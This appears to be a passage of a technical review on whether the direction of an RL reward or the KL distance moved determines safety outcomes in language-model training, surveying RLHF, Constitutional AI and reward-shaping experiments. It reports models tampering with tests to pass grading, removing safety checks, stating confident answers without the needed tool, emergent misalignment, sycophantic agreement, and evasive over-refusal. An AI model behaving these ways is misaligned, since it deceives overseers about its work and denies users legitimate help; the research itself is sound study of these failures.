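Bai and colleagues explained, without using the tilted policy, why reward grows with √K. For a small change in the policy, K grows with the square of the change, while reward grows in proportion to the change. Reward does so because the starting policy had not yet been optimized for it, so there was no reason to expect reward to start at a peak. They concluded that most of RLHF stays in a region where the policy changes only slightly, and they wondered whether training there mainly selects among behaviours the model already has instead of teaching new ones. The same argument applies to a safety score if there is also no reason to expect it to start at a peak, but the score could fall instead of rise.

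The straight lines alone do not establish their conclusion that the changes were small. If the rewards on a prompt have a normal distribution under the base policy, the tilt moves their mean by λσ_r² and leaves their spread unchanged. K is then exactly λ²σ_r²/2, and the line is straight at any K, even when the change is large. At 32 nats, within the range where Wang and colleagues' methods reached their best gold reward, the average response would score eight standard deviations above the base average.

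Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward at a given K. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves such a bound for rewards whose extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution. Rewards with more frequent extremes have a higher ceiling, with an added term that grows in proportion to K itself. For the tilted policy, Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the bound with an exact expression:

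gain in reward = (K + K with the policies swapped) / λ

In the four-response example, the two divergences are 0.111 and 0.120, and their sum is the actual gain of 0.231. The paper presents this result as a disproof of the square-root law. The result does disprove the law as an exact statement, but for small λ both divergences are close to λ²Var₀(r)/2, so the law holds approximately.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with safety

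A developer who trains a model on mathematics might expect ρ to be near zero, since a program that checks answers does not look at safety at all. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, turn this expectation into a theorem about verifiable rewards. They model a response in two stages. The language model first picks a "token path", which is a general pattern of reasoning, from a finite set, and then writes the words. Every path has a fixed probability c of leading to a correct answer and a fixed probability g of leading to a safe one. Training on correctness then multiplies the probability of each path by w = e^(λc) and rescales. Their theorem bounds the resulting drift in safety:

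|change in safety| ≤ |Cov₀(g, w)| / E₀[w]

Their proof in fact establishes an equality, so the covariance gives the sign of the drift as well as its size. The small-λ formula approximates this equality, which Shapira et al. and Monteiro Paes et al. prove for more general scores.

If c and g are independent across paths, then w and g are independent too, so their covariance is zero and safety does not change at any λ. Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence and does not guarantee this. Suppose three equally likely responses earn rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and only the middle one is safe. The correlation between reward and safety is zero, but at λ = 1 the chance of a safe response falls from 33% to 24%, because the tilt adds much more weight to the top response than it takes from the bottom one.

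When the reward on each complete response is either 0 or 1, e^(λr) equals 1 + (e^λ − 1)r. This is linear in the reward, so its covariance with safety always has the same sign as ρ and is zero when ρ is zero. On a single prompt, a pass-or-fail reward that initially favours safety therefore continues to favour it at any λ, provided that training follows the tilted policy. This is not guaranteed for preference-model scores, which can take more than two values.

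Correctness and safety may not be independent. For example, a coding dataset might include a request for malicious software, with tests that check whether the program works. A refusal would fail these tests. If the base model refuses 80% of the time and half of its other answers pass, then ρ is −0.67, and at λ = 1 the refusal rate falls to 68%, even though the tests correctly identify working programs. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that independence can fail with poorly designed rewards or unexpected model behaviour, and suggest a reward of zero outside the target tasks as one way to ensure it.

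A constant reward of zero leaves the tilted policy unchanged on a dangerous prompt only because the mathematics treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on algebra can change its answers to dangerous requests that no reward scored. The theorem does not cover this effect, but the team tested for it and found no loss of safety, on average, after training on mathematics or code.

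When independence fails, the paper limits the drift to √χ² in the worst case. For scores between 0 and 1, this limit is at least twice the earlier one, √(χ² × variance of the score). It also stops being informative quite early. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the base policy earns a 1 half the time, χ² approaches 1 as λ grows, and a limit of 1 allows any change in the score.

### Training that does not reach the tilted policy

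Cho and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model with a KL coefficient equivalent to λ = 1,000. At that value, the tilted policy would answer correctly almost every time on any problem that the base model solves even occasionally. The trained model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so it was evidently still far from the tilted policy. This weakens any claim that the theorem explains the experimental results.

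Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured this shortfall directly. They used the base model's responses to calculate the highest average reward that any policy could reach at each K, then compared that limit with the rewards achieved by best-of-n, PPO and GRPO. One task used prompts designed to provoke harmful responses and a reward model trained on safety preferences; the other was summarization. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit throughout, with n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it on both tasks, even though the researchers searched widely for good settings and reported each method's best run.

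Reinforcement learning thus spends much of its KL on changes that do not raise the reward, and the correlation between reward and safety does not determine what those changes do to safety. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that covers them. Their theorem concerns a proxy reward and a hidden true reward, but a safety score can take the place of the true reward. Let a be the gain in proxy reward, in units of σ_r. Then

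change in safety / σ_g ≥ ρa − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − a²)

The term ρa is the effect of the reward on safety, which changes by ρ standard deviations for each standard deviation of reward gained. The subtracted term covers the worst case, in which all movement unrelated to the reward is harmful. For a tilted policy with small λ, a is almost equal to √χ², so the subtracted term is close to zero and the outcome depends on ρ alone.

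For other policies, a positive ρ guarantees an improvement in safety only if the gain in reward, a, exceeds √(1 − ρ²) × √χ². That threshold is 60% of √χ² when ρ is 0.8. When ρ is 0.3, it rises to about 95%, which leaves almost no room for inefficient training. This threshold applies to the worst case, in which changes unrelated to the reward reduce safety as much as possible. Those changes may instead be harmless, like the stock phrases in the previous section, and then the sign of ρ still determines whether safety improves.

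The bound also requires that the trained policy never do anything that the base policy never does, because a correlation measured on the base policy's responses cannot constrain the safety of behaviour absent from them. A language model gives nearly every response some tiny probability, so the condition formally holds, but a behaviour that appears once in ten million samples will not affect anyone's estimate of ρ. *Correlated Proxies*, which defines a proxy reward by this same correlation, warns that optimization can break the correlation. The lemma shows how this can happen: the covariance that matters at each λ is the one under the current policy, so ρ can shrink or even change sign as the policy changes.

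### Different prompts and different harms

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. For a set of prompts, the change in safety is the average of ρ × σ_g × √(2K) over the prompts, with all three quantities calculated separately for each prompt. Pooling responses across prompts before calculating them can give the wrong sign, because training changes how a model responds but not which prompts it receives.

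A reward can be higher for the unsafe response on every prompt yet appear to favour safety strongly when averaged across prompts. Suppose the base policy is safe 90% of the time on an innocent prompt, where safe responses earn a reward of 5 and unsafe ones earn 6. On an equally common dangerous prompt, it is safe 10% of the time, and the rewards are 0 and 1. Across both prompts, safe responses earn an average of 4.5 and unsafe ones 1.5, but at λ = 1 the overall share of safe responses falls from 50% to 40%.

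A single reward can also correlate positively with safety on some prompts and negatively on others. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of these questions, the average reward was higher for agreeing with the user than for correcting them. The overall effect of such a reward depends on the mix of prompts and on how evenly the base policy splits between safe and unsafe responses to each one, so a developer could change the effect by altering the training data without changing the reward model.

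Safety also has several parts, and a reward can correlate with one but not another. In the four-response example, suppose two responses contain no dangerous instructions and two correct a mistake by the user. One response does both and one does neither. If the reward favours the two corrections, the chance of a correction rises from 0.50 to 0.73, while the chance of dangerous instructions stays at 0.50. The reward has a correlation of 1 with honesty about the mistake and 0 with avoiding dangerous instructions, so whether it counts as a safety reward depends on the harm in question.

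A single reward can also address only a limited number of harms at once. If several safety scores are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with any single reward add up to at most 1. With ten such scores, no reward can have a correlation above 0.32 with all of them. By the combined formula, a reward needs about ten times as much K to improve all ten scores as much as a perfectly correlated reward would improve one.

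## Helpfulness and harmlessness during human-feedback and constitutional training

Arguments for the direction view usually rely on experiments that Anthropic published in 2022 and 2023. The company trained models of up to 175 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless, and found that the two scores could diverge within one training run. The models are now far out of date, but the experiments still offer some of the clearest comparisons between rewards.

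### Over-optimized and under-optimized at once

Early in their RLHF work, Bai and colleagues noticed that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. To find out why, the team sampled responses from a 52-billion-parameter policy at intervals during training and separated the preference-model scores by type of prompt. On red-team prompts, which try to provoke bad behaviour, the policy's scores reached the upper tail of the scores in the preference model's comparison data. On helpfulness prompts, its scores stayed well within the usual range. The team concluded that the policy was over-optimized on harmlessness and probably still under-optimized on helpfulness.

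At each point in training, this policy had a single value of K, averaged over all prompts, and no limit on that value could have suited both types of prompt. Stopping earlier would have left the model less helpful, and continuing with the same prompts would probably have made it more evasive. But the team did not report K separately for the two types. The policy may have moved much further on red-team prompts, in which case a defender of the scalar view could reply that the developers would have had fair warning if they had measured K on those prompts. The diagnosis is also based on preference-model scores and the team's own reading of the responses, not on crowdworkers' ratings.

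Bai and colleagues trace the imbalance to how they collected the data. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on a red-team prompt, so the policy only has to recognize harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful response and the conversation continued from it, so comparisons after the first turn came from conversations that were already going badly. The preference model could learn from these comparisons what to avoid, but they included almost no examples of a good reply to a harmful request. The team would have liked a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator".

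To address this, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, but they say this only partly solved the problem. In a later model, they tested whether the policy gave a higher probability to the less harmful of two responses. This measure did not seem to improve during training, and they suspect the large share of helpfulness prompts is the reason. They also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead of the worst. In early trials, some workers were confused by having to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour, and made errors.

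Other developers have also used the data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the public dataset, counts more than 200 models trained on it and finds that this training can make models overly cautious in ways that differ between demographic groups.

### Evasion without reinforcement learning

Evasiveness also appeared without reinforcement learning, so long training runs cannot be its only cause. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers attacked four kinds of model. One kind used a variant of best-of-16 that showed the attacker the two responses a preference model ranked least harmful. It was the hardest to attack at all three model sizes, harder even than models trained with RLHF against the same preference model, but Ganguli and colleagues observed that it tended to be harmless by being evasive.

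Picking the top two of 16 replies moves the policy by less than the 1.8 nats of ordinary best-of-16, which is a small shift by the standards of reinforcement learning. The preference model evidently ranked evasive replies near the top, and modest selection was enough to produce them. However, this observation is qualitative, as the team did not count evasive answers.

### Preference models that favour the more harmful response

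Bai and colleagues also measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness before any reinforcement learning. They trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa.

The helpfulness-only preference model's accuracy was below chance, meaning it usually gave the higher score to the response that crowdworkers had judged more harmful. If its scores were unrelated to harm, it would have favored the less harmful response about half the time. On such prompts the correlation between reward and safety is probably negative, so optimizing against this model should make the policy more harmful from the start.

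Mixing both types of data largely removed the problem, especially in large preference models. When the team gave harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Meta dealt with the same conflict by training two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (2023) shows safe responses that score high on safety and low on helpfulness, and unsafe responses with the reverse pattern.

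DeepMind used human raters to test how such rewards affect policies. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue agent built on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. For one comparison, the team trained several versions from Chinchilla by reinforcement learning, varying the reward and the training conversations. Raters then compared each version's answers with those of a prompted Chinchilla and tried to make each version break a rule.

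Training on human preferences alone greatly increased how often raters preferred the model, but it also increased how often the model broke rules. Adding a reward for following the rules reduced violations, and so did adding adversarial conversations to the training data. The version with both had the fewest violations, and raters still clearly preferred it to the prompted model. The paper suggests that one reason human preferences might reward rule-breaking is that many of the people who supplied them had never worked on the rules and may have chosen rule-breaking answers without knowing it.

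### The constitutional training curves

*Constitutional AI* tracks several 52-billion-parameter models through training. Bai and colleagues trained one model with a preference model built only from human helpfulness comparisons. Another used human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Two constitutional models used human comparisons for helpfulness and AI comparisons for harmlessness. For one of these, the AI labeller wrote out its reasoning before choosing.

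All the runs used the same hyperparameters and the same set of about 1.28 million prompts, slightly more than half of which were red-team prompts. The helpful-only run therefore included hundreds of thousands of attempts to provoke harm, but its reward came entirely from helpfulness data.

Bai and colleagues measured harm with an absolute harmfulness score from 0 to 4. In the red-team experiments, attackers rated how well they had succeeded in making a model say something bad, and the researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict that rating from the conversation. For each saved copy of a policy, they scored 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked prompts, or 16,384 responses in total.

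The helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the other three became steadily less harmful. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on human feedback. Both started from a pretrained model and used the same prompts and settings, so the important difference was the preference model. The constitutional runs started from a model already fine-tuned on rewritten, less harmful answers, so they had part of their advantage before reinforcement learning.

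The score also has weaknesses. Attackers may have graded by different standards, and about 50 of the 324 carried out roughly 80% of the attacks. The score may not distinguish evasive replies from thoughtful refusals, since both defeat an attack equally well.

*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) describes a later attempt to repeat constitutional training on a small model, Llama 3-8B. It reports that harmlessness metrics again improved, by 40%, while helpfulness fell by 9%. There were also signs of collapse, which the paper attributes to fine-tuning the model on its own low-quality revisions.

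### When human raters disagreed with the score

Crowdworkers were less favourable to the model trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its harmlessness Elo fell late in training, even as its absolute harmfulness score kept improving. The helpful-only model's harmlessness Elo also fell, probably because the model became more willing to help with dangerous tasks, such as making anthrax.

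Bai and colleagues suspect that raters liked the model trained on both goals less as training continued because it became more evasive on red-team prompts. They had told these raters to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent of two responses when both were similarly harmless. But the preference model had learned from older comparisons, collected without that instruction, which probably favoured evasive replies. The company had also changed its pool of raters, which may account for some other differences from the earlier results.

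This is overoptimization in the usual sense if the new raters' judgement counts as the gold reward. But the developers changed their standard after collecting the data for the reward, so the policy may have kept improving by the old standard while getting worse by the new one. More training still did damage, as the scalar view predicts, but it did so by reinforcing a behaviour that had been rewarded from the start.

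The constitutional models were almost never evasive, but they could overshoot in other ways. Over-trained versions responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added the same reassuring phrases to most answers. Asked whether white people are superior, one model rejected the idea at length and then told the user that they were valued exactly as they were. The team tried four changes to the reward:

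- They rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction and accusatory language.
- They drew from 16 principles at random when labelling comparisons, instead of using one principle for all of them.
- They trained the preference model on soft labels, meaning the AI labeller's probability for each response, instead of recording only which response it favoured.
- When the labeller wrote out its reasoning first, it usually ended up almost certain of its choice. They therefore clamped its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than clamping them to between 20% and 80%.

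The team judged these changes mostly by reading responses, so the size of each effect is unknown. New principles can change which response the labeller prefers, and therefore the direction of optimization, whereas clamping only weakens the preference. By the preference-model formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between two responses, and a label of 60% to a gap of 0.4. If the preference model reproduced these gaps, clamping would have about the same effect on the tilted policy as cutting λ by a factor of 11 on red-team prompts. Under the scalar view, it is therefore fair to describe clamping as a reduction in the amount of optimization. Clamping also shifts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, because the team did not clamp the helpfulness labels.

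### The 2023 study of general principles

In a follow-up a year later, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn good behaviour from little more than an instruction to do what is best for humanity. To compare rewards from the same starting point, they took a 175-billion-parameter model that had received 250 steps of helpfulness training and trained three copies of it for 500 more steps. All three runs used the same prompts, half of which were ordinary requests for help.

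The runs differed only in the preference model. The first was trained on 97,706 AI comparisons based on the good of humanity. The second was trained on those comparisons and an equal number of human comparisons of helpfulness. The third was a standard constitutional preference model, trained on a mixture of human and AI comparisons.

Trained without helpfulness data, the policy seemed best around step 250 and then became evasive. Kundu and colleagues illustrate the change with a question about what the model would do if it were invisible for a day in a high school. The starting model proposed spying and pranks. At step 100, it said it would watch people quietly and try to avoid temptation. At step 250, it denied having any desires but still discussed what an invisible person might do. By step 400, it said it was not designed for questions about being invisible, and at step 500 it also offered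 support hotline details.

The policy trained with helpfulness data did not become evasive within the 500 steps. Crowdworkers rated it increasingly helpful and harmless, and by the end nearly as harmless as the standard constitutional model. The other policy's helpfulness fell throughout training. At step 250, crowdworkers rated it as harmless as the standard model, but its harmlessness rating later dropped because they had instructions to penalize evasion.

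Human helpfulness labels record only which response people preferred, so the team converted the AI labels to the same all-or-nothing form when it combined the two datasets. The preference models being compared therefore differed in the form of their labels as well as in their data. In the earlier constitutional work, all-or-nothing labels gave much worse results than soft ones. If they had a similar effect here, they would have hurt the policy that turned out better, so they probably don't explain its advantage.

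The absolute harmfulness score again did not reflect the problem. It improved for all three policies and was best for the evasive one, so a developer relying on it alone would have seen no reason to stop at step 250.

### Whether scores improved with more KL

None of the three Anthropic training papers plots human-judged harmlessness against KL, so these results do not show that harmlessness improved with more KL when the reward included it.

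| Result | Measure of training | Source of the scores | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward curves in the RLHF work | √K | Preference model | Context-distilled model |
| Scores by type of prompt in the RLHF work | Training progress | Preference model | Context-distilled model |
| Elo in *Constitutional AI* | Training sequences | Crowdworkers | Pretrained model for human feedback; fine-tuned model for constitutional runs |
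| Absolute harmfulness in *Constitutional AI* | Stage of training | Model trained on attackers' ratings | As in the row above |
| Elo in the 2023 study | Training steps | Crowdworkers | The same partly trained helpful model |
| Absolute harmfulness in the 2023 study | Training steps | Model trained on attackers' ratings | The same partly trained helpful model |

(A context-distilled model is one that developers have fine-tuned to behave as if it had read a long prompt showing helpful, honest and harmless conversations.)

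Only the RLHF work has curves that use KL, and its plots of reward against √KL are nearly straight lines. The reward is a preference-model score that combines helpfulness and harmlessness, and it became less reliable as training went on. Bai and colleagues tested this by training separate preference models on two halves of their data, optimizing a policy against one and scoring it with the other. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave the policy higher scores than the independent one.

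The team also compared preference-model predictions with crowdworkers' ratings during training, though only for helpfulness. The crowdworkers' ratings improved, but much less than the preference model predicted. Much of the difference arose because the preference model scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers talked with the policies being tested from the first turn.

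K almost certainly grew during the constitutional and 2023 runs too, because training moved the policies away from their starting points and the KL penalty in Anthropic's standard settings was very weak. K may have grown at different rates in different runs, so policies trained for the same number of steps may not have the same K. These papers don't give enough information to work out how much harmlessness a policy gained per nat.

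The missing KL measurements matter less for the central comparison in *Constitutional AI*. The helpful-only run and the run trained on both goals began from a pretrained model, with K at zero and the same harmfulness. If K rose gradually in both runs, both passed through every value up to the smaller of their final values. At each of those values, the helpful-only model was more harmful than at the start and the other model was less harmful, at least by the absolute score. No single curve relating harmfulness to K could therefore fit both runs, whatever their exact K was. The same reasoning applies to the 2023 study, where helpfulness rose with one preference model and fell with another from an identical start.

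More recent work sometimes reports KL directly. In the later fine-tuning runs of *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, the helpfulness reward nearly collapsed at a KL of about 0.3 nats per token, which would be 90 nats for a 300-token answer. The reward is again a model score, and the fine-tuning was for other tasks, so the result does not show at what KL harmlessness training would begin to do damage.

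The imbalance of 2022 has also reappeared in reasoning models. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a run in which the reward on harmful prompts combined a score for harmful content in the model's reasoning with a score for a safe final answer. The answers were soon safe and stopped improving, but the reward for harmful reasoning continued to drive training. The reasoning grew more harmful even on innocent prompts, where the model gave less helpful answers and refused more often. The paper attributes this partly to a KL budget shared by harmful and harmless prompts.

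## Experiments that change the reward and keep the training method

The Anthropic comparisons changed the preference model and kept the algorithm the same, but nobody plotted their harm ratings against K. In several later experiments, researchers similarly trained copies of one model against different rewards and compared how safe the copies were. Most of these studies also omit K, so copies that differ in safety may also have moved different distances from the starting model. The studies are weaker evidence for the direction view if that difference in distance could explain their results.

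### Opposite rewards

The simplest way to change only the direction of optimization is to reverse the sign of the reward. For a tilted policy with small λ, K is about the same for both signs because it depends on λ², while the change in safety switches sign. At larger λ, the two values of K can differ if the reward distribution is skewed.

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for confidence, without judging whether its responses are safe. The reward is the negative of a response's average entropy per token, so it is highest when the model is confident about each next word. Models with earlier safety training tend to be more confident when they refuse than when they comply. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy averaged 0.48 for safe responses to jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around refusals) and 1.16 for harmful ones. Rewarding confidence should therefore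 encourage refusals, and rewarding uncertainty should discourage them.

The team trained each model with GRPO for 30 steps of 512 unlabelled prompts. They then tested it on 100 harmful requests combined with 20 jailbreak methods, and defined the defence rate as the share of attempts that failed.

| Reward | Defence rate, Llama 8B | Defence rate, Qwen 3B | Maths score, Llama 8B | Maths score, Qwen 3B |
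|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.3% | 84.7% | 49.0% | 66.3% |
| Confidence | 99.1% | 98.7% | 51.2% | 66.4% |
| Low perplexity (a similar measure) | 98.7% | 97.6% | 50.8% | 65.5% |
| Random | 85.2% | 84.9% | 48.6% | 60.7% |
| Uncertainty (reversed sign) | 72.1% | 76.3% | 45.3% | 56.2% |

The random reward is a useful control because it keeps the training but removes the direction. Safety barely changed, although Qwen lost 5.6 points in mathematics, so the training evidently changed the model. But random updates partly cancel out, and this run may have moved the model less on harmful prompts than the other runs did. The paper reports the KL penalty but not the resulting K.

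The scalar view doesn't explain why the confidence run became much safer, since that run also moved. It might explain why safety and mathematics fell together in the reversed run, which may have moved further. A policy can become more uncertain almost without limit by spreading its probability over ever stranger text, whereas a policy rewarded for confidence can settle on a stock refusal.

Shen and colleagues also varied the KL penalty while rewarding confidence. The defence rate rose from 93.6% at the equivalent of λ = 100 to 98.3% at 200, 99.1% at 1,000 and 99.7% at 10,000. (GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, so λ here applies to reward measured in standard deviations.) A tighter penalty, meaning a lower λ, made the safety gains smaller, the opposite of what step 4 of the scalar view predicts.

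With the weakest penalty, general reasoning fell by 5.6 points and programming by 3.7. Training beyond 30 steps also increased the risk that the model would refuse innocent requests. The defence rate doesn't measure these refusals, because every test prompt is harmful and one of the judging methods only looks for openings such as "I'm sorry". The model's gold reward may have peaked well before its safety score did.

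Researchers can also reverse a reward by using a grader that rewards wrong answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on requests for code or for health, legal or car-maintenance advice. In each domain, one grader rewarded secure code or accurate advice, and another rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice. The team then asked the model 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

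The original o3-mini scored 0% on this test, and the models trained with good graders never became misaligned. With bad graders, misalignment grew during training and became substantial in many domains. The exception was bad health advice, where training collapsed and the model reached neither a high reward nor any misalignment. A version of o3-mini trained without safety data also started at 0%, but bad graders made it more misaligned than the ordinary version.

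How the team chose checkpoints matters in these experiments. In runs with good graders, they took a checkpoint shortly after the reward stopped rising, which happened quickly. In runs with bad graders, they took the last checkpoint before more than 5% of answers were incoherent, or 15% under a looser standard. For the collapsed run, they picked a checkpoint arbitrarily.

These rules do not equalize the amount of optimization. O3-mini presumably gave mostly accurate advice already, so it could satisfy the good grader with little change, but it had to change its behaviour substantially to satisfy the bad grader. If K was close to zero in the first case and large in the second, the scalar view also predicts the observed result. Longer training with the good grader might not help, because when nearly every response earns full reward, the reward no longer favours some responses over others.

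Another experiment in the same paper is harder to explain by distance. The team trained two copies of a model from the o3-mini family on the same kinds of programming task. One copy was trained with a grader that missed when the model altered the tests meant to check its code, and the other with a stricter grader that detected this. By the end, the copy with the weak grader was cheating about 80% of the time, while the other almost never cheated at the same training step.

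Neither copy gave a misaligned answer to the 44 questions, but they differed on more specific tests. When a question required a tool that the model didn't have, the cheating model became more likely during training to state an answer confidently anyway, and the other became less likely. The copies diverged in the same way in scenarios where they could remove safety checks to improve efficiency. A third test, about events after the model's training data ended, showed no increase for the cheating model. On the first two tests, the copies began with the same behaviour and moved in opposite directions, so no single curve relating deception to K could fit both.

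The graders never scored answers to the questions about ruling the world or removing safety checks, so the tilted-policy formula, which treats each prompt separately, predicts no change in those answers. The paper connects the spread of misalignment to internal "persona" features, which might also give early warning of it.

The scalar view better explains another of the team's findings. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, it sometimes became incoherent and misaligned within 5 to 10 steps, even when the data were harmless. Bad data were only slightly and inconsistently worse than good data. Training did less damage when GPT-4o had first lightly rewritten the examples, keeping most of the content but bringing the wording closer to its own. This suggests that distance caused much of the problem. However, this was supervised fine-tuning, and misalignment was below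 1% among models that passed the coherence threshold.

### Rewards that ignore safety

Developers often train models for mathematics, programming or other skills with rewards that don't account for safety. OLMo 3, a family of open models, can be used to compare several such rewards. Its RL-Zero versions were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested five of these versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on two sets of harmful requests. An AI judge assessed whether each answer gave substantive harmful help. For SORRY-Bench, one of the two sets, the paper also used the benchmark's own judge to measure how often each model complied.

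| Training objective | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Complied, SORRY-Bench's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| Mix | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| General | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |

The safest and least safe of the trained models are about 45 points apart on both benchmarks. Training on mathematics changed the scores little by comparison. The fall of 3.9 points on 436 SORRY-Bench prompts is within the margin of error, and the rise of 3.8 points on 1,200 AILuminate prompts is borderline. Changes this small are roughly what one would expect if correctness in mathematics had almost no correlation with safety.

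The training data changed along with the objectives, so the audit cannot separate the effect of a reward from the effect of the prompts. The paper warns against treating the comparison as controlled. The base model also received its prompts in plain text-completion format, while the later models used chat templates. This difference affects comparisons with the base model but shouldn't explain the gap between the trained models.

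K is missing here too. Most of the trained models were safer than the base model on SORRY-Bench, which contradicts the idea that safety always falls with more optimization. The results do not rule out a curve in which safety first improves and then declines as K increases. With only one checkpoint per objective, the five models could be assigned whatever values of K fit that curve. Ruling it out would take several checkpoints from each run.

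A model can also have a low unsafe rate without refusing, because the judge counts any answer without substantive harmful help as safe, including a useless one. In the audit, another OLMo model's compliance fell to zero at a high enough sampling temperature because its output degenerated. The instruction-following model may have learned to refuse, or it may satisfy the form of a request while providing little content.

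Cho and colleagues' theorem predicts no drift in safety when correctness and safety are independent. They compared six models before and after training on checkable answers, using five sets of harmful prompts. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 4, changed by an average of −0.019 (confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006). The share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

These averages conceal a pattern. The largest test set, with 1,000 prompts from a collection called BeaverTails, gave the following harmful-response rates:

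| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |

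The model that started out least safe improved, and all the others became slightly worse. Without the two runs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average increase on this test set is 2.8 points. The increase for the 32-billion-parameter model is nearly four standard errors, so it is probably not noise, although that model showed no clear decline on the four smaller test sets. Its KL penalty was ten times as strong as that of the team's own 7-billion-parameter models.

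This pattern fits a modest version of the scalar view. If training on mathematics changes answers to harmful prompts roughly at random, it will tend to make a model that usually refuses less safe, and may make one that usually complies safer. The effect on safety would then depend more on the starting model than on the reward.

The two runs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct come closest in this study to changing only the reward, but different groups trained them on different data. The average harmfulness score fell from 1.45 to 1.20 after training on code and rose to 1.55 after training on mathematics, though the harmful-response rate rose slightly in both. The two runs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B used the same kind of reward but different algorithms, and their harmful-response rates ended 14.6 points apart. The choice of algorithm may therefore matter as much as the choice between code and mathematics.

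Cho and colleagues draw their strongest contrast with supervised fine-tuning. Two models fine-tuned from the 32-billion-parameter model on examples of reasoning became much more harmful, by 0.83 points on the harmfulness scale and 24.8 percentage points in the harmfulness rate. The paper concludes that verifiable rewards are what preserve safety. But the comparison also changes the training method and the source of the text. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, which tends to keep K low, so the contrast could be due to distance. Without K for either group, the comparison supports both explanations about equally.

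### Reward shapes at the same KL

An older study did match K. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO. For each goal, helpfulness or harmlessness, they used the same starting policy, prompts and reward model throughout, and changed only the shape of the reward. One set of runs maximized the raw score r, and the other maximized

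u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and r_ref is the score of a response that is already good enough. For harmlessness, this was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". The transformed reward is the log-probability that a rater would prefer the response to the reference. It rises steeply for poor responses and flattens for good ones.

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At λ = 1, the raw reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. The transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. A reward model can hardly judge such small differences reliably, so the raw reward changes the policy a lot in response to what may be an error.

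The team varied the KL penalty to obtain policies at many values of K. The transformed reward needed a weaker penalty to reach the same K, because a policy gains little by moving further once its responses are good enough. At every K, policies trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons, as judged by a larger preference model and a prompted PaLM 2, neither of which was used in training.

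At about 14 nats, the policy trained on the raw harmlessness reward also gave similar replies to different questions and often told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Bai and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2022. The transformed reward made it much less common.

This is strong evidence that K alone does not determine the outcome, because the policies had similar K and the rewards came from the same model. The harmlessness runs also used harmlessness prompts, so their K reflects prompts that matter for safety. But both rewards rank the responses to any prompt in the same order and favour harmless ones. The experiment therefore compares better and worse versions of one direction and cannot show that opposite directions give opposite results.

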